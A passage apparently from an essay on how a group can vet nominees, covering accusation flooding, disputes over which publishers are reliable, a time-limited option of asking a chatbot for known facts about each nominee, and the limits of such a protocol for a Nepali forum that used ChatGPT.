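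A nominee's opponents can abuse this step by flooding the forum with accusations. Limiting each camp to the same number of claims would help, but a true accusation might then go unchecked. The group may also disagree about which publishers are reliable, particularly when most of the press supports one side. Naming the publisher at least lets members argue openly about its reliability.

If the group has only ten minutes, the experiment by Zhi and colleagues suggests that starting with a chatbot may be better than starting without one. Members could still agree on one or two requirements first, then ask it for the known facts about every nominee under each requirement, with missing information marked and no ranking. They would lose most of the debate and the chance that someone who knows a nominee personally will speak up.

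The protocol assumes that the group has already decided who may take part. Using ChatGPT more carefully would not have made the Nepali forum more representative of the country.
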